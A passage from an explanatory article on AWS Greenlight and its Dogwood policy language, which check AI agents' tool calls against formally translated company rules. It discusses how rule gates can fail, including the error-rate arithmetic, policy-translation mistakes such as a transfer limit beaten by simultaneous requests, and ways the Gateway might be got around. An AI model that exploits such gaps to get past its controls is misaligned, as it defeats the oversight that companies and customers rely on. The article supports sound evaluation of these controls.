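| Half | 61% | 39% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 99% | 63% |

Even if half of all errors break a rule, about four runs in ten still contain an undetected error. The rules would have to block 99% of errors to reduce that to one run in a hundred. The chance that the agent completes all 1,000 steps without any error, blocked or not, is 37% in every row, because the rules do not change how often the agent makes errors. After a blocked step, the agent must find a correct alternative or a person must finish the work.

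The table may understate the benefit, because it counts all errors equally. A company will write its strictest rules about the mistakes it fears most. If the blocked half includes every large payment to a stranger and the other half is mostly clumsy emails, Greenlight has removed most of the harm. That is a good reason to use Greenlight, but it is not a reason to expect the agent to do the work correctly.

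In Garman's keynote example, as TecnoAndroid describes it, a family of four with a baby has to change flights. They need seats together, and their bags must move with them. An agent could follow rules about both and still book them on a flight three days later, even though an earlier one had room.

Bice offered a stronger rule, that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. A gate can enforce part of this by refusing to let the agent cancel a booking until it has confirmed a replacement. But if the airline cancels the flight, the passenger is stranded unless the agent acts, and a gate that only blocks actions cannot make the agent act. InfoQ reports that AWS plans for Dogwood to support rules about what must eventually happen, so the language did not have them in August.

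### Who checks the translation?

Garman told the conference that agents using Greenlight never break their specified rules, and that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". Bice was more careful in an interview with the Czech magazine Computertrends, published as *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He said that the proof applies only to the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. He also described safety as a property of a system but trust as a property of a relationship, and called Greenlight one tool among several.

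The two executives agree if "specified rules" means the rules in their logical form. Garman's remark about misinterpretation is much harder to defend, because someone or something has to interpret the company's documents before any logic can be applied.

In the process AWS describes for Dogwood, software splits a document into single rules and sets aside those that the language cannot express. It translates the rest, and a compiler checks that each result is well formed and refers to tools and fields that exist. If the compiler finds a mistake, the software tries again. AWS warns that this validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant". The document's owner has to judge that by comparing each sentence with its translation.

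This can be difficult even for a short rule. InfoQ describes a $5,000 limit on transfers that fails when an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up *completed* transfers, it allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has completed yet. Adding up *requested* transfers instead would block the third. The two versions differ by one word, and a compliance officer who knows banking but not concurrent software could approve the wrong one.

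AWS gives no accuracy figure for its Dogwood translator, and coverage of the launch has given none for Greenlight's. The closest figure is for a different AWS product, which checks a chatbot's answers against a policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* claims "up to 99% verification accuracy" for that product, but only where the translation into logic is unambiguous. The figure therefore excludes the cases in which a translator is most likely to make mistakes. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) also says that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

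Garman's own arithmetic also applies to the rules. If each rule has a 0.1% chance of being wrong after translation and review, the chance that all of 1,000 rules are right is again 36.8%. The mortgage-technology company LoanLogics, an early user, says lenders receive thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. Some mistakes would only make a rule too strict, which wastes time but does little other harm. But a rule that is too loose would let the same bad action through every time.

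People also have to settle conflicts among the rules, which Greenlight can point out but not resolve. A company's lawyers and its finance department, for example, may want incompatible things. According to Computertrends, the announcement describes creating rules in minutes or hours, but Bice declined to estimate how long it takes to convert a company's policies.

### Plans so far

The customers mostly describe plans. Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to check that its agents follow airline policies, and LoanLogics wants an audit trail for each mortgage decision. ServiceNow is adding the service to its own software for managing agents. Reports differ on how far along Delta is. UA.News reports that Delta is considering the service, while MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* reports Garman's statement that Delta is working with Greenlight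 on flight rebooking. None of these companies appears to have published results, and there seems to be no independent evaluation, which is unsurprising for such a new service.

For now, a customer has good reason to expect that the Gateway will refuse any single refund above a fixed amount, as long as every refund passes through it. That is a much smaller claim than saying an agent can be trusted with high-stakes work. To support the larger claim, AWS or an outside evaluator would need to measure several things.

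Translation is the easiest to test. Evaluators could invent thousands of tool calls, ask a company's experts which ones its written rules allow, and compare the answers with Greenlight's decisions. If the experts and Greenlight agreed on 3,000 fairly chosen calls, evaluators could be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one call in 1,000. The tests should include simultaneous requests and parallel sessions, since AWS's examples show that rules can fail in those cases. A team of professional attackers, like the one that tried to take over the Little Bird helicopter, could look for ways around the Gateway and the sandbox.

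The share of errors that the rules catch will differ between companies, so each customer has to measure it. Greenlight can already show which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked, and a company could run this on calls it knows were mistakes. Many companies may lack the records to do this. Expansión cites a survey by SAP LeanIX in which 98% of organisations had deployed agents or planned to, but only 17% could see how well their agents performed and followed rules.

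A company whose staff still approve each action can collect the evidence before it ends those approvals. It could run Greenlight alongside the staff for a few months and note every call that they refused but the rules would have allowed. It would also need to check a sample of the calls that both approved, because staff who approve hundreds of actions a day make mistakes too.
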